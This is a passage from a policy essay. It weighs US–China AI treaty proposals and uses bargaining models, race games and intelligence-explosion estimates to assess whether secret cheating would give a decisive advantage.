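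Under Plan A, the world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal failed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. To prevent this, the plan includes an unusual penalty, under which the parties would destroy the data centres built since the deal began. Each side could also destroy the other's computing capacity if it was willing to lose its own.

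In the scenario, China is losing the AI race, and the treaty would give it an enforced tie. Because companies would publish their methods, Chinese developers could also catch up with American ones. Kokotajlo counts this as a benefit because he thinks it is dangerous for a few companies or one government to control the most powerful AI. An American president who cares mainly about staying ahead would see China catching up as the strongest reason to refuse.

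A review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. The scenario describes one such dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators think it is too dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten, and eventually Xi agrees to a ban. The reviewer doubts that either country would put its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes.

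The reviewer adds that a missile launch shows up on radar, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify destroying data centres. One country might also depend less on AI chips than the other, and so gain from destroying both sides' chips. The authors reply that even a loosely organised deal would improve on the present situation. They may be right, but a leader could agree and still be too frightened of the penalty to sign.

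Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives a range of 3 to 15 per cent for individual authors, and says they put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. He objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of Plan A as a forecast, but its authors describe it as a recommendation, and it still gives negotiators something specific to argue about.

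Kokotajlo imagines the deal as ongoing cooperation rather than a single signing ceremony. He compares it to the Allied cooperation of the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb programme. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

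### A ban on superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence altogether. Miotti (2026), who heads the non-profit ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the United States should ban it at home and then seek an international agreement under which every member prevents its development on its own territory. Members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to build it. Miotti wants the ban to begin at once because he fears that better algorithms and smaller chips could make superintelligence too easy to hide within a few years.

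Miotti offers China no special reward. He argues that no country, China included, has an interest in anyone building a machine that could overpower every government. He answers doubts about feasibility by pointing out that people were also pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But that is weak support for a ban on development. Several more countries acquired nuclear weapons after the non-proliferation treaty, and Miotti wants to stop countries from building superintelligence, not just from using it.

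Miotti also doesn't say where ordinary AI development ends and a forbidden attempt at superintelligence begins. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, do draw a line in their draft agreement of November 2025, and they draw it very low. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that it takes:

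- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, nobody needs permission.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

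The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format often used for training. A hidden cluster of 16 running at half that speed could still break the rules, but it would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one.

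Limits on computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little more than four years a developer could match a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today with only 10²² FLOP, for which the draft requires no permission. So the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, but exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

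An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and room for a few others. Almost every country would have to join. The proposal estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

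The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, and until governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse and concentrated power. That could take decades. China would get an equal seat on the council and the right to check American compliance for itself. The agreement would also give up the American lead, as the draft openly acknowledges. That might attract Beijing, but it makes support in Washington very hard to win.

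Scher and colleagues concede that no government is yet willing to sign. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations as political support grows. Even an incident hotline could therefore be an early step towards the halt they propose.

### The case against signing anything binding

Some opponents of treaties worry about this kind of progression. In *AI Dialogue with China* (2026), published shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the free-market think tank R Street advised the United States to talk to China but not to sign anything. It warned that useful conversations can gradually lead to binding limits, which hurt whichever side complies with them.

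R Street gives two historical examples of arms treaties failing. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and stayed in it while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI would invite both kinds of cheating, because it has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage and forbidden research looks the same as permitted research.

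In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) add that countries could never agree on what "safe" means, since people within a single country don't. They doubt that companies or governments would let foreign inspectors examine valuable models and code. They also expect authoritarian countries to ignore any limits and use the time to catch up with or overtake the United States. Thierer works at R Street, so the two articles are less independent than they might look.

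The naval example is weaker than it sounds. By R Street's own account, the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, and Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving. A decade of restraint followed by a warning might be quite a good result for AI. The biological weapons example is stronger, but that convention had no inspections. Plan A and the MIRI draft both depend on inspections, though inspectors might not be able to catch cheating.

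R Street is also only partly right about tonnage. It says that a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside it, reveals little about what the model can do. The MIRI draft uses computation instead, which is a better measure. But efficiency improves every year, so computation would slowly become a poor guide to what models can do unless research stopped as well.

McBride and Thierer's point about safety is most damaging to the conditional treaty, because its limits depend on experts from rival countries agreeing that a model is dangerous. A fixed limit on computation doesn't require such agreement. McBride and Thierer also worry that limits on AI could restrict speech protected by the American constitution, and a ban on research seems especially likely to be challenged in court.

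McBride and Thierer's prediction that China would catch up is correct for Plan A, which calls for letting other countries catch up. They disagree with Plan A about whether keeping the lead is worth the danger of racing. In January 2025 they thought others were exaggerating that danger. Their view is harder to defend now that, as Singer notes, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

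Narrow agreements avoid most of these objections. Reporting an accident doesn't slow down a country's companies, and a rival doesn't get ahead by failing to report one. The opponents largely accept this. R Street supports hotlines, voluntary norms and crisis channels, and McBride and Thierer call dialogue on AI safety wise. The remaining worry is that narrow agreements could gradually lead to broader ones, but an American president couldn't adopt the MIRI draft until Congress acted, which would give opponents plenty of time to object.

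### Which proposals Aschenbrenner's argument touches

Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout applies to Plan A, Miotti's ban and the MIRI draft from the start, and to the conditional treaty once its limits begin. It doesn't apply to incident reports, the exchange of testing methods or Bishop's dialogue, because they require neither intrusive inspections nor giving up a lead.

In Plan A, as in Aschenbrenner's proposal, China accepts a deal while it is behind. But Plan A argues that fear of losing is enough, and that China need not have given up hope of dominance. Its reply to the critical review concedes that this account of China's motives would be much weaker if China caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. On this view, whichever country is falling behind will be keener to bargain. Aschenbrenner would have China accept American leadership, whereas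 Plan A would give China parity.

Miotti and the MIRI researchers disagree with him more fundamentally. Breakout tempts a country only if it expects to control what it builds. They think nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, so a country that secretly built one would destroy itself along with its rivals. If Trump and Xi both came to believe this, much of the temptation to cheat would disappear. If only one of them did, he would still have to worry that the other would cheat.

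| Proposal | Needs intrusive verification? | Requires giving up a lead? | Does Aschenbrenner's argument touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | No | No | No |
| Singer's exchange of testing methods | No | No | No |
| Bishop's Strategic AI Dialogue | No | No | No |
| Conditional treaty in the South China Morning Post | Yes | Possibly, once danger signs appear | Yes, once limits begin |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
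| Miotti's ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes, in the race to superintelligence | Yes, unless leaders think nobody could control it |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless leaders think nobody could control it |

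## When two rivals gain more from a bargain than from a race

Aschenbrenner expects China to bargain only after it has lost hope of winning. Political scientists have long studied the similar question of why governments go to war when both sides could avoid the losses by agreeing on terms. Their answers suggest that a government may prefer a deal even when it has a good chance of winning, and that having almost no chance doesn't guarantee it will accept one.

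### Why a costly contest leaves room for a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the fact that war wastes money and lives. Both sides would therefore do better to agree on the likely outcome beforehand than to fight. Fearon thought a common explanation for war, that each side expects to gain more than it loses, was incomplete because it leaves out why the two sides couldn't find a settlement they both preferred to war.

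He imagined two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range. If one person were a better fighter, the range would move in his favor but stay just as wide, because a fight would still waste $40.

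Fearon described three things that could prevent a deal. Governments may hide or exaggerate their strength and determination. They may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

He doubted that indivisible stakes cause many wars, because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have used them to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that if two countries want something that only one can have, they could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses from fighting. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to accept the result.

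Governments could divide the chips, the profits or the votes on a joint council, as some of the treaty proposals suggest, even though superintelligence can look indivisible because one country will get there first. Making sure that each side keeps its share is harder.

### A toy race

The following toy example applies Fearon's reasoning to an AI race. The numbers are invented.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Racing has a 0.2 chance of ending in catastrophe for both, and a treaty would remove that risk. Both governments believe the United States has a 0.7 chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 to the United States and 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 to China. Those add up to 80, so a treaty would give the two countries another 20 to share. Both would gain from any deal that gave the United States between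 56 and 76 and China the rest.

Now suppose the United States pulls far ahead and both governments put its chance of winning at 0.95. Racing is worth 76 to the United States and 4 to China, so a bargain would still leave them 20 more to share. China has lost nearly all hope of winning and would settle for much less, but a deal was also available before it lost hope. An American government might still want to wait for a bigger lead to get better terms, but both countries would face the risk of catastrophe in the meantime.

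### When both sides expect to win

Aschenbrenner's argument is much stronger if the two governments disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose both accept that racing carries a one-in-five risk of catastrophe, but the United States puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while China puts its own at 0.5. If the prize is worth 100, racing looks worth 64 to the United States and 40 to China. Together they would want at least 104 from a bargain, so no division of the prize would satisfy both.

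If China's estimate of its own chance falls to 0.3, racing is worth only 24 to China, and a deal becomes possible again. With these numbers, China does have to lose some hope before it will bargain, but its estimate only has to fall slightly below 0.45. A government that gives itself a 44 per cent chance has not given up hope. If both sides were more confident, say 0.9 for the United States and 0.7 for China, China's estimate would have to fall below 0.35. The United States could also make a deal possible again by becoming less confident.

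Shared fear of catastrophe can have the same effect as lost hope of dominance, even if neither government changes its mind about who would win. If both raise their estimate of the risk from 0.2 to 0.3, racing is worth 56 to the United States and 35 to China, which leaves 9 to share in a bargain.

So far, the example has treated catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. Most leaders would presumably rather lose to a rival than see AI kill their own people. If both governments rate catastrophe just over 10 points worse than losing, both can again gain from a bargain, even at the same odds. If they rate it 100 points worse, they have 36 points of gain to share.

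| What the governments believe | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put the US chance at 0.7 | 56 | 24 | 20 |
| Both put the US chance at 0.95 | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| US puts its chance at 0.8, China puts its own at 0.5 | 64 | 40 | Nothing |
| As above, but China lowers its own chance to 0.3 | 64 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.8 and 0.5, but both put the risk of catastrophe at 0.3 | 56 | 35 | 9 |
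| 0.8 and 0.5, but both rate catastrophe 100 points worse than losing | 44 | 20 | 36 |

The two rivals might find it hard to bring their estimates of victory closer together. Fearon argued that two fully rational governments with the same information should agree on the odds, so if they disagree, they know different things or at least one is reasoning badly. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of winning, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies but couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plans. An AI company's unreleased model creates a similar problem, because a convincing demonstration could help the rival copy it.

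Much of the disagreement about AI probably arises simply because nobody knows how the technology will develop. Two experts can read the same papers and reach opposite conclusions, so sharing more information might not help much. Fearon also knew of no clear case in which a rival's refusal to back down in a crisis convinced leaders that they were less likely to win. Chinese leaders are therefore unlikely to lower their estimate of their own chances just because Washington sounds confident.

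Evidence of danger may be easier to share, since both governments can see an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face. But a frightened government has a reason to hide its fear. In the toy example, raising the risk to 0.3 reduces the minimum China would accept from 40 to 35, and an American negotiator who knew this could offer less. A leader who dismisses the danger in public may mean it, or may be trying to get better terms.

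### A promise the winner could break

Suppose China has lost hope of AI dominance. Racing is worth only 4 to it, and the United States offers a deal worth 15 if the United States keeps its word. The offer consists mostly of things the United States would do after winning, such as sharing the benefits of AI and leaving the Chinese government alone. If Chinese leaders think there is only a 20 per cent chance that it will do them, and expect nothing if it doesn't, the deal is worth 3 to them, so they would do better to keep racing.

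A bigger offer might not solve this. The United States could promise at most 24 without doing worse than racing, and at the same odds that promise would be worth 4.8 to China, barely more than racing. A more generous promise also gives the winner more to gain by breaking it.

Sabotage might look better to China than either option. An even race is worth 40 to China, so an attack on American data centres with a one-in-five chance of restoring an even race would be worth 8, even if failure left China with nothing. This overstates the value of sabotage, since a failed attack could start a nuclear war, which would be much worse than nothing. But a government that expects its rival to rule over it might take the risk.

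In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that American military power ultimately backed the nuclear non-proliferation regime. The same power could hold China to an AI agreement but not the United States, so this precedent doesn't make the American promise more believable.

Fearon's account of preventive war, in which a declining country attacks before its rival grows stronger, describes the same problem. The declining country fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can dictate terms, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both countries would prefer a reliable guarantee to a war, but they know that any guarantee will be worthless once the rising country is dominant.

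Powell worked out how large a change in power must be to cause such a war. In his model, fighting destroys a share *d* of the prize, and the declining country expects its chance of winning to fall by Δ if it waits. If it cares enough about the future, it will fight now when:

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side is what the country would lose by waiting, and the right side is the cost of fighting. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the country will attack when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. A China that expected its chance to fall from 50% to 5% would attack, while one that expected a fall from 30% to 5% would be exactly at the threshold.

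The result depends heavily on how much of the prize fighting would destroy. If a war would destroy half of it, no change in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile. This is one reason to hope that nuclear weapons would restrain a country that was losing the AI race. If an attack would destroy only 5 per cent, a fall in power of just over 5 percentage points would be enough. A military planner might expect cyber-sabotage to destroy this little. But in Powell's model a war settles the dispute for good, whereas the United States could rebuild a damaged data centre.

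Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country facing defeat might well try a limited attack with cyber operations or conventional weapons. They say the United States could race without a serious risk of war if China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, if the United States hides its progress, or if China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. On their account, hope can keep the country that is behind from attacking. Aschenbrenner's prediction is nearly the opposite, since he expects a country without hope to negotiate.

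War games give some support to Katzke and Futerman. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players who were behind in one simulated race regularly went to war. It also found that cooperation was difficult, and warned that a government might attack a rival whose companies neglected safety. Players in a war game risk nothing, so this is fairly weak evidence about what Xi would do.

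The United States could make its promise more believable by carrying out part of it before winning the race, for example by handing over chips or placing some data centres under joint control. Fearon noted that a rising country can gain by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, because this makes its rival less likely to attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a built-in processor that could enforce agreed rules. A government would then have to defeat the hardware to break its promise.

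All of these measures would help China trust the offer, but they would also reduce American control over AI. Aschenbrenner's plan has a serious tension because a larger American lead increases China's need for a deal but gives it less reason to trust one.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A deal can also fail before anyone has won, if each side would gain by breaking it first. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate.

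In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If an AI race works this way, Aschenbrenner is right to worry about cheating, and it matters little whether China still hopes for AI dominance, because even two governments that both wanted a treaty would have reason to break it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

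- If both countries hold back, each gets 10.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

A country whose rival holds back gets 10 by also holding back but only 2 by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would get more than 10 by racing.

With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work with imperfect inspections. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and if racing alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back.

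The disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone is better than a mutual halt. Katzke and Futerman think winning alone is worse, because a rival might attack, the developer might lose control of the AI, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow American democracy. They argue that an AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if nobody could control it, so anyone who expects superintelligence to bring military dominance should take loss of control seriously. They don't estimate how likely it is.

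The argument about democracy is less convincing as a prediction of what governments will do. It gives American citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but a president who expected to control the AI might see the extra power as an advantage. Aschenbrenner would also reply that a country with a large lead could slow down and make its AI safe.

A government that fears AI may still race if it fears its rival more. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as the disaster. The United States would therefore build it. A treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, and Katzke and Futerman rely on inspections to do this. They accept that no realistic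 promise could change a government's incentives when its survival is at stake.

If the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather cooperate as long as the other does, talks between the two governments could be very valuable. Fearon thought two countries could easily solve such a problem by communicating. If Trump and Xi are closer to Fearon's gunslingers, who would each rather shoot the other in the back than live in peace, talking won't be enough.

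### What formal models of AI races find

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed an early formal model of an AI race, in which competitors can go faster by neglecting safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this model, competitive pressure and knowing too much about a rival's progress both make a catastrophe more likely.

The finding about knowledge seems to conflict with Fearon, who treats secrecy as an obstacle to peace, but both could be right. Information about a rival helps two governments agree on terms, but without an agreement it might persuade the one slightly behind to cut corners. Opening up laboratories without also agreeing on limits could therefore be dangerous.

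Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe published another model in 2022. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes it as combining a nuclear arms race, in which countries weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, with a patent race, in which finishing first brings a reward and the outcome is uncertain. An AI race has features of both, so a model of either one alone would probably miss something important.

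Roussel and colleagues' own model covers the choice between racing and pausing. Two countries choose at the same time, and they assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe while pausing is safe. What the countries do depends on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and how uncertain they are that superintelligence is possible. The model has four main results:

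- If both countries fear catastrophe enough, both pause.
- If they fear a rival's victory more, both race, especially when they are close to parity.
- In some cases both prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it doesn't trust the other.
- If the leader is cautious and the country behind is less afraid, the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

These results support part of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a close race is dangerous when fear of catastrophe is low. They also count against his expectation that a clear lead will persuade the losing side to negotiate, because the country behind may see the leader's caution as its chance to catch up. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when both sides are less certain that superintelligence is possible.

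The study is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, but they rely heavily on open letters and polls. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, which is very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

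In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The participants weren't running governments, and someone who is behind may still hope to catch up, so the experiment doesn't quite test what people do once they have lost hope. Still, it is some evidence that a growing American lead could make China take more risks before it makes China negotiate.

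### What the toy example leaves out

The toy example gives the loser nothing, which is probably too extreme. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) argues that neither country is likely to gain a lasting, dominant lead, partly because Chinese companies are only months behind. Suppose instead that the winner gets 70 and the loser gets 30. If the United States puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and China puts its own at 0.5, racing is worth 49.6 to the United States and 40 to China, which leaves about 10 for them to share through a deal. The same beliefs made a deal impossible when the winner took everything. Governments can therefore disagree more about who would win and still reach a deal if they expect losing to be tolerable.

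The risk of catastrophe would also not stay fixed at 0.2. Racing leaves less time to make AI safe and encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, so a fast race could be much more dangerous than a slow one. A treaty would not remove all the risk, because other countries or companies might still build a dangerous system. If a treaty reduced the risk only to 0.1, the two countries would have 10 to share instead of 20, minus the cost of inspections.

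The example also treats each country as a single person who bears all the losses and receives all the benefits. A president might gain politically from a race while everyone else bears most of the risk, or might want a treaty that Congress would reject. Even if both leaders wanted a deal, they could spend years arguing over how to divide the gains while their companies kept racing.

Finally, the example assumes that both countries keep the treaty once they sign it, but either might try to get ahead by secretly restarting development. If the American chance of winning were more than 25 percentage points higher when the United States cheated first than when China did, then with a 0.2 risk of catastrophe, no division of the prize would give both countries reason to comply. Whether the gap could be that large depends on how quickly a secret project could pull ahead.

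## Whether secret cheating would bring a decisive advantage

A government that secretly restarts AI development gains a decisive advantage only if it finishes before anyone can stop it. A breakout therefore succeeds only when:

time to reach a decisive advantage < time others need to detect the programme + time they need to respond

Suppose other countries would need four months to discover a secret programme and three more to stop it. They would stop a 12-month programme five months before it finished, but a five-month programme would finish two months before they could stop it. If inspectors could find the programme in one month instead of four, other countries could stop the five-month programme too.

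Aschenbrenner assumes that a cheater would need little time to gain a decisive advantage, but the time needed depends partly on the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would freeze AI at roughly its level when the treaty began, so a cheater would have to do all the remaining work in secret. Plan A lets companies keep improving their models up to a shared ceiling, so by the mid-2030s a cheater would start much closer to superintelligence. Plan A relies on inspected data centres to make up for this.

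No government would know these numbers in advance. A president who expects a rival's secret programme to take 12 months, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it would take five, still has reason to worry. So fear of cheating could wreck a treaty even if cheating would have failed.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A five-month breakout would almost certainly require an intelligence explosion. AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

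But AI can do much of the research without setting off an explosion, because new ideas also get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how much AI would have to help before progress could keep accelerating without extra staff or chips. They measured AI capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

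1. A company needs algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient to gain one point on the index.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so 15 per cent more effort should eventually bring algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient.
3. If a one-point gain makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, each gain therefore pays for the next one.

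They estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI coding agents were of doubtful use, and mid-2026. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

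The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But an average since early 2025 doesn't show recent changes, and the help researchers get from AI has been growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months.

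The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that a 1 per cent increase in research effort improves algorithms by 1.2 to 1.9 per cent, whereas Cunningham and colleagues assumed 1 per cent. With the higher figures, the threshold would fall to between 8 and 13 per cent, and an actual return of 9 per cent would be close to or past it. This comparison is rough because the two groups define research effort differently, but it suggests that the gap between 9 and 15 per cent offers little reassurance. In a research note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

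In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is compatible with Amodei's claim the same month that AI was advancing drastically faster, because progress can speed up a great deal without doubling. But it means the explosion Aschenbrenner described had not visibly begun at one of the companies best placed to start it. Chan and colleagues also think AI has not reached the threshold, though they expect newer systems to be approaching it.

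### How far a secret programme could get

Chan and colleagues estimate that if companies fully automated AI research and nothing else held them back, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Most of the gain comes late, so this supports Aschenbrenner less strongly than it seems to. Suppose a cheater starts with fully automated research, and each month's worth of progress (at today's pace) makes its research about 5 per cent faster. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the tenfold increase after 18 months.

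| Months since the cheater started | Pace compared with today | Total progress, in months at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 times | 3 |
| 7 | 1.5 times | 9 |
| 12 | 2.5 times | 18 |
| 18 | 10 times | 46 |

If the other countries respond after seven months, the cheater has made about nine months of progress, but if they take 18 months, it has made nearly four years of progress. Halving the time to detection would therefore do much more than halve the cheater's gain. Nine months is not much more than the lead American companies already have over Chinese ones, and that lead has not allowed the United States to dictate terms to China. However, nine months of progress could matter more when AI is close to surpassing human researchers than it does today, so even a quick response might come too late.

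The example also implies, absurdly, that the pace would become infinite after 20 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He emphasises the time that AI needs to get from one improvement to the next. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a secret programme that relied on them could complete only two in seven months. A cheater could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained, but nobody knows how much better that would make it.

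A secret programme would also have fewer chips than an open one, and it would need them for experiments as well as the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the models, but it might if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

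Even excellent algorithms might be of little use in a small hidden data centre. There is evidence that many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. A cheater with 10 units of compute would then reach a capability of 100 whether its algorithms had a quality of 10 or 1,000. Reality is presumably less extreme, but to the extent that it works this way, a limit on chips would slow a cheater even if AI did all the research.

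A five-month breakout therefore looks difficult in late 2026, but the obstacles seem weaker for a treaty that has to last until 2035, especially one that lets AI research become fully automated before then.

### How large the lead is, and whether China would know

A cheater's advantage also depends on where its rival starts. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate is six to seven months. A May 2026 study cited by Chan and colleagues found that open models, which anybody can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Many of China's strongest models are open, but the study didn't compare Chinese models with American ones.

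All these estimates cover only models that companies have shown publicly. They exclude the models American laboratories use internally, which would do the research in an intelligence explosion. A benchmark gap is also fairly weak evidence of who could run more copies of a model or put it to military use sooner.

A lead of a few months could grow into a much larger one. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader in the example above, but six months later. When the rival starts, the leader is ahead by seven months of progress, measured at today's pace. A year later, the leader is ahead by 28 months of progress, although the rival is still only six months behind on the calendar. Cunningham and colleagues warn more generally that developers with small differences in skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

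So an intelligence explosion could give the United States something like Aschenbrenner's two-year lead in technology. But he wanted the lead partly so that the United States could afford to slow down, and how long it could do so depends on its lead in calendar time. If the leader in the example stopped for six months to check that its AI was safe, the rival would catch up. A lead of two calendar years would require China to fall much further behind than the 13 to 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates it would trail without any copying. Theft could also eliminate the lead. Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might get through it faster if it took fewer precautions.

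China would also have to notice that it had lost, or his offer would seem premature. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney expects Chinese intelligence services to follow American AI closely, but he thinks they would find it far harder to predict what the technology would do. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they could mistake a growing American lead for a company's wasted spending.

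Chinese leaders have another reason for hope because the gap has varied between four and 14 months, and they have watched their companies catch up before. Any particular setback might be temporary, which is a weakness in Aschenbrenner's prediction that they will "know they won't win".

### Superintelligence against nuclear weapons

A country that got far ahead would still have to turn its lead into power over a rival with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks it could. With a lead of a couple of years, it could use better sensors and swarms of tiny drones to disable most of the rival's arsenal, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. With a lead of only a few months, it could perhaps use superhuman hacking to shut down the rival's armed forces before building much new hardware.

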